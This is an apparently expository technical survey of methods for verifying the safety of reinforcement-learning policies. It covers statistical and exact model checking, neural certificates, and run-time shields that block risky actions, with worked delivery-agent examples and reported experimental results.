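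A program can safely stop a run if it knows the run has entered a group of states it can never leave. Daca and colleagues infer this from the run itself, using a known lower bound *p*min on every nonzero transition probability in the chain. If a run keeps moving between two states, and one of them has an exit, the chance of missing that exit on *k* visits to that state is at most (1 − *p*min)ᵏ. With *p*min = 0.01, 500 visits to each state give more than 99% confidence that there is no exit. An earlier method also needed the number of states, and the run lengths it required grew exponentially with that number.

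Without *p*min, no number of visits would be enough, because an exit could always be too rare to detect in the sample. An engineer can read *p*min from a PRISM model without building the full state space. For a physical system, the smallest transition probability is usually unknown, and a tiny one makes the method slow. At *p*min = 10⁻⁷, 99% confidence requires 46 million visits to each state. Setting a deadline avoids the problem, but the result then doesn't cover what happens after the deadline.

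### Open choices in an MDP

A simulator also needs a rule for choosing actions. When a model leaves choices open, PRISM picks among the actions uniformly at random and displays a warning. In the delivery example without retries, this gives a crash probability of 0.100, although the probability ranges from 0.010 to 0.183 depending on the policy. D'Argenio and colleagues give the example of a computer virus that can choose which machine to infect next. A network operator wants to know what the most effective virus could do, but random choices would model a careless one.

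One method samples policies as well as runs. At every choice, the program feeds the policy's identifying number and the states visited so far into a hash function, which determines the action. A policy therefore always acts the same way after the same history, and the program can simulate it repeatedly without storing it. The program tries many policies briefly, drops the worse ones and spends the remaining runs on the rest. For a given set of policies, this can cut the number of runs by a factor of more than *N*/(2 + log₂ *N*), where *N* is the number of runs needed to test one policy. With *N* = 18,445, the factor is over 1,100.

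The number of policies to try depends on how common the extreme ones are. With 100 deliveries, a randomly chosen policy takes about 50 fast trips, and the riskiest of 100 such policies takes about 62, for a crash probability of 0.73. The all-fast policy has a crash probability of 0.87, but only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰ is all-fast. Apart from statistical error, the worst sampled policy therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum crash probability, which may be much higher. In 2025, researchers extended strategy sampling to trade-offs between several objectives, such as reward and safety. A finite sample again shows trade-offs that some policy can achieve, but doesn't guarantee that they are the best available.

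Bounding a probability from both below and above requires a model. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) presented a method of this kind with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which means that the answer is within a chosen precision with probability at least 1 − α. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes the general procedure, which resembles Lu and Yi's certificate but also handles requirements without a deadline. The procedure gives each transition probability a confidence interval and a share of α, then bounds the maximum violation probability from below and above. If the gap between the bounds is too wide, it collects more samples.

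The program needs either the set of possible transitions or a lower bound, *p*min, on their probabilities. With the lower bound, it can rule out an unobserved transition once the intervals leave less than *p*min of the probability unaccounted for.

Earlier methods of this type used Hoeffding's inequality for every transition. Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100 by using better intervals and allocating none of α to transitions that cannot affect the answer. For the delivery agent, changing the interval roughly halves the bound. After 1,000 crash-free trials of each slow delivery, Lu and Yi's formula gives an upper bound of 0.121 on the probability of at least one crash in ten slow deliveries. A one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, with α split equally over the 20 combinations of delivery and route, gives 0.058.

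Estimating every transition gives up the main advantage of sampling, because the work and memory again grow with the number of states. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, such methods often solve models with tens of thousands of transitions. Engineers do not need these estimates when they already have the policy that the agent will use and can count its violations directly.

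## Verifying trained neural policies

A trained network chooses the action in every state of an MDP, so an engineer can use both exact and statistical model checking. But nobody can tell from the network's weights how it will act in every state, and there may be far too many states to list. If the model is small enough, the most direct solution is to run the network in every state it can reach.

### Building the induced Markov chain

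Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a tool of that name that connects trained networks to Storm. The engineer supplies the network, a finite model of the environment in PRISM's language and a PCTL formula. The tool then works through the model as follows:

1. It takes the initial state, converts it to the inputs that the network expects, and runs the network to get an action.
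2. It looks up where that action can lead, and adds those states and their probabilities to a Markov chain.
3. It repeats this for every new state until there are none left.
4. It passes the finished chain to Storm, which solves the reachability equations.

The result is the exact probability, apart from numerical error, that the policy violates the requirement in the model. The requirement does not need a time limit.

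The tool runs the network once per reachable state and never analyses its weights, so it works with any architecture and the network's size hardly matters. A larger network makes each query slower but does not add any states.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a network with four layers of 512 neurons and more than half a million weights. The network takes 47 measurements of a patient as input and chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The patient model has only 717 states, because its builders grouped about 17,000 patient records into clusters of similar conditions. Under the network's policy, a patient survives with probability 0.8751. Storm also calculated that this is the highest survival probability any policy can achieve in this model and that the lowest is 0.633, so no policy could meet a limit of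 0.1 on the probability of death.

This exact result covers only the average patient of each cluster. Real patients differ from these averages, so the network may choose differently for them. Gross found that the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the input that most influenced the network's choice in 93.4% of states. This is a concern because a policy that mostly continues or adjusts the last dose can be optimal in the model and still do badly with new patients.

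The number of reachable states is what limits the method. In Gross and colleagues' largest test, an agent on a square grid had to avoid two obstacles. Three objects on a grid with *n* rows and columns can be arranged in *n*⁶ ways, so each extra row and column adds a great many states. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the results were:

| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
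|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 110 minutes | failed |

Building the chain took most of the time, but fixing the policy made the model smaller. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid, which has 119 million transitions. The trained policy still reached nearly every state in that MDP but used only about a quarter of the transitions. In a taxi task, fixing the policy also cut the number of states from 8,576 to 252.

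### Networks that randomise

Many training algorithms produce a network that gives a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each action. The induced chain then averages over the actions:

P(*s*′ | *s*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) · P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the method to stochastic policies. Averaging over a policy's possible actions matters because the most likely action can be a poor guide to the risk. Suppose a network for the ten deliveries (without retries) always chooses the fast route with probability 0.3 and the slow route with probability 0.7. An engineer who checked only the most likely action, the slow route, would calculate a crash probability of 0.010 over the ten deliveries. The policy's crash probability is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0067 per delivery, or 0.065 over ten deliveries, which exceeds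 the limit of 0.05.

Randomising the policy can also make the chain much larger. The usual output layer, softmax, gives every action a probability above zero, so the policy can reach every state that any policy can reach. In a case like the taxi task, the reduction in states would disappear.

### Networks written by a language model

Model checking can also guide the construction of a network. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a large language model generates all the weights of a small policy network from a task description, without training. Storm then calculates the probability that the policy meets a PCTL requirement. If the policy falls short, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to a maximum number of rounds.

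The experiments used two language models and three environments. In all 18 runs, the first network achieved the highest possible probability before any feedback. All six runs with a more complex safety requirement, written with PCTL's until operator, also ended with a policy that met it.

In one of those six runs, the researchers repaired the network using a dataset of optimal actions. This raised its accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the safety requirement, which it met again after one round of feedback from the model checker. A network can copy the optimal policy more closely and still become less safe because accuracy weights every example in the dataset equally, whereas the probability of a violation depends on how often the policy reaches the states where it errs and on what happens there.

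### Sampling runs with the network as an oracle

When a chain is too large to build, an engineer can sample runs from it. Deep statistical model checking, which dates from 2020, uses the network as an oracle. Whenever the simulator reaches a state with a choice of actions, it sends the state to the network and takes the action the network returns. If the network picks an action that is not available in that state, the method treats this as a separate kind of failure and ends the run in a special "stalled" state.

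The method was tested on Racetrack, a game in which a car has to cross a finish line without hitting a wall. At each step the network chooses one of nine accelerations, and with probability 0.2 the road is too slippery for the choice to take effect. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A heat map showed the estimated probability of a crash from every cell of the map, accurate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

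These maps revealed faults that the average reward did not show. On one track, training for 90,000 runs instead of 70,000 raised the average reward slightly, but the probability of reaching the finish from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network whose training runs always began at the starting line never learned to drive one half of the ring. Starting the runs from random places fixed this.

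If the confidence error α is 0.05 for each cell, up to 30 estimates on a map with 600 road cells can be expected to miss the true probability by more than 0.01. The engineer can lower this limit by dividing α among the cells.

The developers enlarged one track by dividing its cells into smaller ones, until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed from each cell hardly changed, but the time per cell grew in proportion to the width of the map, because a longer track takes more steps to drive. Half-trained networks took the most runs to test. Untrained ones nearly always crash and well-trained ones nearly always finish, so a small sample is enough for both.

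A precision of 0.01 is far too coarse for a strict limit such as 0.001. For that limit, the zero-failure rule requires 2,995 runs without a failure from each starting state, or 2,995 in total from randomly drawn starting states if an average over them is enough.

### Enclosing a continuous system in a finite model

In a physical system, speed and position can take infinitely many values, so an engineer cannot query the network in every state or sample runs from every starting point. The engineer can instead group states and assume the worst about each group. COOL-MC can do this on a small scale. For example, if the real taxi has no accurate fuel gauge, the tool can group several fuel levels and allow any action that the network would choose for any of them. This leaves some choices open, so the result is an MDP, and Storm calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of a violation.

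*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies the idea to continuous states. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, divides the state space into boxes, each giving a range for every variable. It requires the environment's equations and the probability of each kind of fault, such as the machine carrying out an action twice.

Suppose a car is between 4 and 6 metres behind another. Its network brakes if the gap is less than 5 metres, which widens the gap by 1 metre, and otherwise accelerates, which narrows it by 1 metre. With probability 0.2, the car carries out the action twice. MOSAIC would proceed as follows:

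1. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box. The bounds do not settle which action the network picks, so it cuts the box in two and tries again. Here it ends up with one box from 4 to 5 metres, where the network brakes, and one from 5 to 6, where it accelerates.
2. For each box and each possible fault, it calculates a new box that contains every state the car could reach. From the second box, the gap will be between 4 and 5 metres with probability 0.8 and between 3 and 4 metres with probability 0.2.
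3. It repeats this up to the chosen horizon. If a box contains any bad state, the whole box counts as bad.
4. It treats the boxes as the states of an MDP in which the "choice" is where in a box the car really is, and calculates the highest probability of reaching a bad box.

If a gap below 3.5 metres is a violation, the box from 3 to 4 metres counts as bad. The one-step bound is then 0.2 for every car that starts between 5 and 6 metres, even one at 5.8 metres, which cannot come closer than 3.8. Splitting the starting box at 5.5 metres lowers the bound to zero for cars that start beyond that point and leaves it at 0.2 for the rest. MOSAIC refines its results by splitting starting boxes whose bounds are too high.

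Bacci and Parker prove that the calculated maximum is never lower than the true probability for any state in the box. It can be much higher, because the calculation may combine the worst part of one box with the worst part of the next even when no real run passes through both.

The MOSAIC experiments tested networks with three layers of 64 neurons on two balancing tasks. For a pendulum, which has two variables, MOSAIC produced about 225,000 boxes and took 50 minutes. For a pole on a moving cart, which has four variables, it produced about 75,000 boxes and took 30 minutes. Both tests used a horizon of only seven steps, while training runs could last up to 1,000.

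*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to networks that randomise their choice of action. Its method splits the state space until the probability of each action varies little within a region, rather than looking for regions with a single action. The model then has a range for each transition probability, and the calculation uses the worst case. Within a three-hour limit, the method analysed 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for one car following another and six for a pendulum.

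These tests also show how much the shape of the regions can matter. With octagons, the method proved that the ball would not stop bouncing within 20 steps, so the true probability of a violation was zero. With rectangles and a shortcut that merges regions to save time, the upper bound was 0.63. In the car-following task, the bound ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings, so the policy would have met a risk limit of 0.05 under only some of them. A bound above the limit therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe.

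Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by whether statements such as "the gap is less than 5 metres" are true of them. Their algorithm starts with a coarse grouping. If the grouped model seems to exceed the risk limit, the algorithm checks whether the cause is the grouping or the policy. If the cause is the grouping, the algorithm adds a statement that separates the states in question. This extends Vinzent and colleagues' earlier method for non-probabilistic systems to probabilistic ones.

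The algorithm decides whether the policy meets a given limit. Running it with a series of limits gives both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation. A lower bound above the permitted limit would prove the policy unsafe, which MOSAIC's upper bound cannot do. In experiments, the algorithm found useful bounds, while translating the same problems into input for existing probabilistic model checkers was ineffective.

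### Certificate functions

All the methods so far follow the system from state to state. A certificate function avoids this by giving every state a number, *V*(*s*), that is never negative and measures how dangerous the state is. Suppose a run ends when it reaches its goal or a bad state. The probability of reaching a bad state is at most ε if:

- *V*(*s*) ≤ 1 in every starting state;
- *V*(*s*) ≥ 1/ε in every bad state;
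- in every other state, the average of *V* over the possible next states is at most *V*(*s*).

Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. To prove the bound, let *p* be the probability that a run reaches a bad state within *n* steps, and let *V* keep its last value once a run has ended. *V* starts at 1 or less and never rises on average, so its average after *n* steps is at most 1. The runs that have reached a bad state contribute at least *p* × 1/ε to that average, and the others contribute at least zero. Hence *p*/ε ≤ 1, which gives *p* ≤ ε. This is true for every *n*, so the bound holds with no time limit.

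For example, the model checker's certificate for a single delivery with retries had upper bounds of 0.022 at the depot, 1 after a crash and 0 after a safe delivery. Dividing these by 0.022 gives *V* values of 1, 45.5 and 0, which meet all three conditions for ε = 0.022.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter third condition, which requires *V* to fall by some fixed amount on average at each step. *V* cannot keep falling this way without becoming negative, so a run must eventually end. The certificate then proves that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the policy reaches its goal without entering a bad state on the way.

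### Checking a neural certificate

For a continuous system, *V* is usually a neural network too. One program, the learner, trains it to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. The conditions could still fail between the samples, so a second program, the verifier, checks the entire state space.

The verifier divides the space into small cells and calculates how much *V* falls on average in one step from the centre of each. It handles random noise by dividing the possible noise into cells too and taking the highest value of *V* in each. It also needs a Lipschitz constant *K*, an upper limit on how fast the average fall can change with distance. If *K* is 20 and no point in a cell is more than 0.01 from the centre, the average fall anywhere in the cell differs from that at the centre by at most 0.2. A fall of more than 0.2 at the centre therefore proves the condition for the whole cell.

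If a cell fails but the condition holds at its centre, the verifier divides the cell further. If the condition is false at the centre, dividing the cell cannot help, so the verifier sends that point back to the learner as a counterexample and training continues. The learner adjusts both the policy and the certificate, so the policy that passes may differ from the original and may earn less reward.

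Strict limits make the check harder because *V* has to be steep. For ε = 10⁻⁶, *V* must rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the bad ones, so *K* is huge and the cells must be tiny. Badings and colleagues train the network to output the logarithm of *V*, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also found a way to calculate smaller values of *K*.

With these changes, they certified a limit of 10⁻⁶ for each of four tasks with two variables, in under three minutes on average. Testing a policy against that limit would take 3 million runs without a failure and still leave a confidence error of 0.05. The certificate has no confidence error and covers every starting state, provided the equations and the noise distribution are correct.

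Adding variables makes the problem much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially. For a planar robot task with three variables, the method certified a bound of 10⁻⁴ but not 10⁻⁶. For a task with four variables, it certified 10⁻⁴ within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because the policy may be unsafe or the learner may not have found a certificate.

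*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns certificates for systems that change continuously in time instead of in steps. If the certificate reaches a level β at the edge of the unsafe region, the policy reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so a risk limit of 0.001 requires β = 1,000. According to the paper, ordinary trained controllers often cannot achieve a high probability, so engineers keep retraining them with little idea of what to change. Its method therefore learns the controller and certificate together, though still for no more than five variables.

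Reinforcement learning may be able to supply certificates without a separate search, because many algorithms already learn a value function, which predicts the future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to choose rewards so that, if a policy meets its requirement with probability 1, its value function contains a certificate. In one, the engineer obtains the certificate by subtracting the value function from its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). A verifier would still have to check the result. The theory does not yet cover requirements met with lower probability, so it cannot certify a limit such as 0.001 on the probability of harm. The experiments used small grid worlds.

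### Policies with memory

A recurrent network has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step, so its choice can depend on what happened earlier. This helps when the agent cannot observe the whole state. But the environment state alone no longer determines the action, so the induced chain needs a separate state for each combination of environment state and memory. If each step has two possible outcomes and every history leaves a different memory, 20 steps can produce over a million different memory values.

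COOL-MC supports only policies without memory. Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state, which makes the model larger. Sampling avoids this because the simulator only has to store the policy's current memory from step to step.

An engineer may also want to know how a recurrent policy behaves in a particular situation, regardless of what happened before it. This requires knowing which memory states are possible. Some tools enclose all of them in one large region, but that region also contains states that no history can produce. If the policy misbehaves only in those impossible states, the tool may report a risk that does not exist or reach no conclusion.

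Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by running the policy and collecting the memories that occur. Their method, RNN-ProVe, uses these to estimate the probability of the undesired behaviour, with a stated error and confidence. They tested it on tasks for one agent and for cooperating teams. As with any sampling method, it can miss memories that arise only after rare events, which may be the ones that lead to harm.

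### What sizes the methods have handled

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) compares the running times of several tools on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a formation-flying task, the pole on a cart and a simulated moon landing. These tests check only whether a small error in the sensor readings could change the network's action in a single decision. The survey describes the lack of standard benchmarks for requirements that cover many steps as an open problem.

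Testing whether sensor errors change a network's individual decisions does not establish a limit on the probability of harm over a run. A delivery network that always takes the fast route would pass this test perfectly but still crash in 18% of its runs.

The survey also finds that many tools perform about equally well on the collision-avoidance system but differ widely on the other tasks. Those that give up strict guarantees in favour of probabilistic ones tend to cope better with large problems. The same is true of the methods for whole runs, although their largest cases come from different tasks and computers:

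| Method | What the engineer needs | Guarantee | Largest case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced Markov chain (COOL-MC) | A network to query and a finite model | The exact probability in the model | 1.8 million states, 52 million transitions | Number of reachable states |
| Deep statistical model checking | A network to query and a simulator | An estimate with a stated precision and confidence error | Almost 150 million states | Rare violations |
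| Finite model of a continuous system (MOSAIC and its successor) | The network's weights, the equations of the environment and the fault probabilities | An upper bound for every starting state, up to a horizon | Four variables for 7 steps, or two for 20 | Long horizons and many variables |
| Certificate function | The equations, the noise distribution and usually freedom to adjust the policy | An upper bound for every starting state, with no deadline | Five variables | Many variables and steep certificates |

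## Blocking risky actions at run time (shields)

An engineer who cannot verify a neural policy in advance can put a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield checks each action as the agent proposes it, so the engineer does not need to know how the policy works. A typical shield works as follows:

1. The engineer builds an MDP of the parts of the environment that matter for safety, and labels the bad states.
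2. A model checker calculates *x*min(*s*), the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state *s*.
3. From these values it calculates the risk of each action, *x*min(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *x*min(*s*′). This is the probability of harm if the agent takes action *a* now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.
4. At run time, the shield looks up the risk of the proposed action. It passes the action if the risk is acceptable and otherwise substitutes a safer one.

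A shield can also act earlier, by giving the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe both versions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They warn that a shield that replaces actions during training has to stay on afterwards, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield replaced.

### Classical shields

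Alshiekh and colleagues' shields allow no chance of harm. Their example is a hot-water tank that must neither reach 100 litres nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. Once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The agent learns to use as little energy as possible within these rules.

The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100, and the agent could not close the valve in time. To find such limits, the algorithm treats the environment as an opponent that can choose any flow within the stated ranges. It finds the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of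 those states. The engineer has to specify the environment's possible behaviours but not their probabilities.

Classical shields guarantee that the agent never violates the requirement and that the shield never interferes with a policy that is already certain to satisfy it. But when almost every action carries some tiny risk, a classical shield may block nearly everything. In the delivery example, both routes can end in a crash, so the shield would block both. A common variant permits only the actions with the lowest available risk, which would force the delivery agent to take the slow route every time.

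### Shields that tolerate some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with the best available risk. Their δ-shield passes an action if

δ · *x*min(*s*, *a*) ≤ *x*min(*s*),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1, an action can be up to ten times as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has no risk at all, the rule blocks every action that has any.

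They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts. The safety model does not track which dots remain, which cuts the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹², and the shield looks only ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, computing the shield took about five and a half hours. The shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent won no games because ten steps were too few to avoid being surrounded.

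A shield that looks further ahead can prevent many more unsafe runs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent picks one of two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, while the other offers more reward but can end in an unsafe state. With a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent learned to take the risky road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps or more ahead, no runs were unsafe. In another task, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

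### How acceptable actions add up

Brorholt and colleagues use a fixed threshold instead of a ratio. Their shield allows an action if its risk is at most, say, 0.05. In the delivery example, this shield would never block anything. The fast route has a risk of 0.029 on the first delivery (0.02 from the trip itself and the rest from nine slow trips afterwards) and a lower risk on later deliveries. An agent that always proposes the fast route therefore passes all ten checks and crashes with probability 0.183.

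The δ-shield has the same problem. With δ = 0.1, it allows the fast route on the first eight deliveries and blocks it on the last two, which gives a crash probability of 0.151.

Each check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, and it does not count the risk the agent has already taken. This has the same effect as giving an agent a fresh risk allowance every time it re-plans. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the requirement with high probability. They mention a stricter rule that assumes the worst possible behaviour after each action, but note that it may leave the agent with no permitted action. Under this rule, even the slow route would have a risk of 0.167 on the first delivery, because nine fast trips might follow, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 would block both routes.

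### The impossibility theorem

A better shield would keep track of the whole run, but even this is not enough to recover both classical guarantees. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove this with a very small MDP. Chance sends the agent to a left state or a right state, each with probability 0.5. In both, the agent chooses between a safe action and a fatal one, which always leads to a bad state. The risk limit ε is 0.5. There are four agents that do not randomise:

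| Agent | Action in the left state | Action in the right state | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| B | Fatal | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | Safe | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| D | Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

A shield that never blocks agent B must allow the fatal action in the left state, and one that never blocks agent C must allow it in the right state. A shield that never blocks either agent therefore also allows everything agent D does, so it fails to enforce the limit.

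A shield cannot distinguish agents B and D in a run that goes left, because they behave identically there and differ only in what they would have done on the right. The risk limit applies to the average over both kinds of run, but the shield has to decide from a single run. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every ε strictly between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 the problem disappears, because a single fatal action is enough to show that the agent breaks the limit.

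The theorem concerns shields that must work for any agent. An engineer who knows the policy and can build its induced Markov chain can use model checking to determine directly whether the policy complies.

### Incurred risk

Heck and colleagues describe two shields that each keep one of the guarantees in full and weaken the other. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It keeps a running total, called the incurred risk:

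incurred risk = Σ *p*ₜ · [ *x*min(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *x*min(*s*ₜ) ].

The sum covers the steps of the current run, including the proposed action. The bracketed term is the extra risk of the chosen action compared with the safest one, and *p*ₜ is the probability that a run follows the same path up to step *t*. The shield allows the proposed action if the sum is at most ε − *x*min(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

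For the ten deliveries, the lowest possible risk is 0.0100, which leaves an allowance of 0.0400. Suppose the agent always proposes the fast route:

- The first fast trip adds 0.0188.
- The second adds 0.98 × 0.0188 = 0.0185, for a total of 0.0373.
- A third would add 0.0181 and bring the total to 0.0554, so the shield blocks it.

The agent takes the slow route from then on, and its crash probability is 0.047, just within the limit of 0.05. The shield would also let the agent randomize on the third delivery, taking the fast route with probability 0.15, as the best policy does.

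The total is accurate here because an agent that does not randomise has only one way to complete its deliveries without a crash, so the shield needs no assumptions about other branches. It does need them in the two-state MDP. A fatal action in either the left or the right state has an incurred risk of 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is within the allowance. The optimistic shield therefore allows everything agent D does, although D is certain to cause harm. This shield never interferes with a compliant agent, but it intervenes only when a compliant agent could not have made the choices in the current run.

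The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible in every situation that did not arise. It adds up how much safer the agent's actual choices have been than the most dangerous ones, and permits risky actions only once this total is large enough. It keeps every agent within the limit, but it blocks the fatal action in both states, so it interferes with B and C. In the delivery example, it would force the agent to take the slow route eight times and then let it take the fast route twice. The crash probability is again 0.047, but the agent takes its risks at the end of the run instead of the beginning.

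### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than it needs to be. In the two-state MDP, a shield could allow the fatal action on the left and block it on the right. Agents A and B could then act freely, and no agent could exceed a risk of 0.5. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it could not leave any more policies unchanged without becoming unsafe. A shield that blocks the fatal action on the left and allows it on the right, which favours agent C, is also saturated. For agents that randomise, a saturated shield can divide the permitted risk between the two states, for example by allowing the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right.

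The proof that every MDP has a saturated shield relies on the axiom of choice and gives no general way to compute one. Someone also has to choose among the many saturated shields, since each favours different compliant agents.

Another way around the theorem is to get more information from the agent. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) makes the agent divide a risk budget among the possible next states, as in McMahan's algorithm. The agent declares the division along with each action, and no state may receive less than its lowest possible risk. Agent B would assign 1 to the left state and 0 to the right, and agent C the reverse, so the shield could let both act. Agent D would have to assign 1 to both states, and the average of 1 exceeds its budget of 0.5.

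This guarantees that the limit holds during and after training, and the best policy under the shield is close to the best policy the limit allows. But the agent has to learn to make these declarations, so the shield cannot simply be added to an existing agent. The method also requires a model of the risks. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of risk, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

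### Building a shield from logged behaviour

Heck and colleagues also show how to approach a saturated shield step by step, using a log of what an agent has tried to do. The procedure starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then takes each entry in the log, which consists of a history and the action proposed after it, and does the following:

1. It adds the action to those the shield permits after that history.
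2. It calculates the highest probability of harm that any agent could now cause under the shield.
3. It keeps the addition if that probability is at most ε, and otherwise removes it.

In the two-state MDP, if the log contains a fatal action on the left and then one on the right, the procedure keeps the first because adding it raises the worst-case risk only to 0.5. It rejects the second, which would raise that risk to 1. If the entries came in the opposite order, the shield would permit the fatal action on the right instead. An unimportant action early in the log can therefore cause the shield to block a more useful one later.

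The same method works without a log. The shield starts strict, records what the agent proposes in each episode, and applies the three steps when the episode ends. It blocks a risky action the first time the agent proposes it after a given history, but may permit it in later episodes.

Updating the shield immediately, before deciding on the proposed action, would break the guarantee. Suppose agent D starts an episode under the strict shield and is sent left or right at random. If it goes left, it proposes the fatal action, the worst-case probability of harm rises only to 0.5, and the shield permits the action. The same happens if it goes right. Agent D therefore causes harm in every run, even though each updated shield would be safe if it had been in place from the start. The shield assigns the allowance after the random move, so the fatal action on either side can receive all of it. Updating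 between episodes avoids this because the shield is fixed before the random move.

### What the shields block in practice

Heck and colleagues compared their shields with earlier ones in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. In each environment they used three risk limits and tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They built the log-based shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour.

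The table gives the results at a risk limit of 0.2 for the greedy agent in the larger drone task, which has about 87,000 states.

| Shield | Probability of harm | Share of actions blocked | Enforces the limit in every MDP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0 | No |
| Classical (safest actions only) | 0.000 | 84% | Yes |
| δ-shield, ratio of risks | 0.000 | 84% | No |
| δ-shield, difference between risks | 0.139 | 9% | No |
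| Optimistic | 0.586 | 3% | No |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 84% | Yes |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 26% | Yes |
| Built between episodes | 0.197 | 27% | Yes |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 0.000 | 84% | Yes |

The shield that ignored history did no better than the classical shield in this test. The other two shields built from behaviour used almost the whole allowance and blocked less than a third as many actions as the classical shield. The δ-shield based on differences allowed less harm than these two and blocked fewer actions. But an engineer could not have relied on it, because in the power-management problem it blocked none of the greedy agent's actions and left the probability of harm at 0.479, despite a limit of 0.01. The shield built from a log kept that probability at 0.010 and blocked 21% of actions, compared with 23% for the classical shield.

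Logs help less when an agent rarely repeats itself. For the random agent in the smaller drone task, the shield built from a log blocked 28% of actions at every limit, the same as the classical shield. This is probably because each permission applies only after one exact history. A shield that ignores history can reuse what it learns whenever the agent returns to a state, and it blocked only 19% in the same task with a limit of 0.2.

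Run time was not a serious obstacle. On a single processor core, the shield built between episodes handled at least 700 actions a second in episodes of 50 steps, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. It was slower in longer episodes, but even at 200 steps a decision took less than 4 milliseconds on average. None of the shields added more than 500 megabytes of memory use. All of these results assume that the MDP is an accurate model of the environment.

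### Adding a shield to a training program

Until recently, adding a shield to a reinforcement-learning program required considerable knowledge of formal methods. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library built on Storm that works with Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. The engineer supplies a PRISM model, a safety property and a threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action once, before training. During training, it either hides the blocked actions from the agent or replaces them. If no action meets the threshold, it permits the least risky ones.

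They tested it on a grid where the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent fell into the lava only a few times during training, whereas the agent without a shield kept falling in even after it had learned to reach the goal. In another test, the agent had to avoid an adversary that followed a fixed patrol route, but the library calculated the shield as if the adversary would always make the most harmful move.

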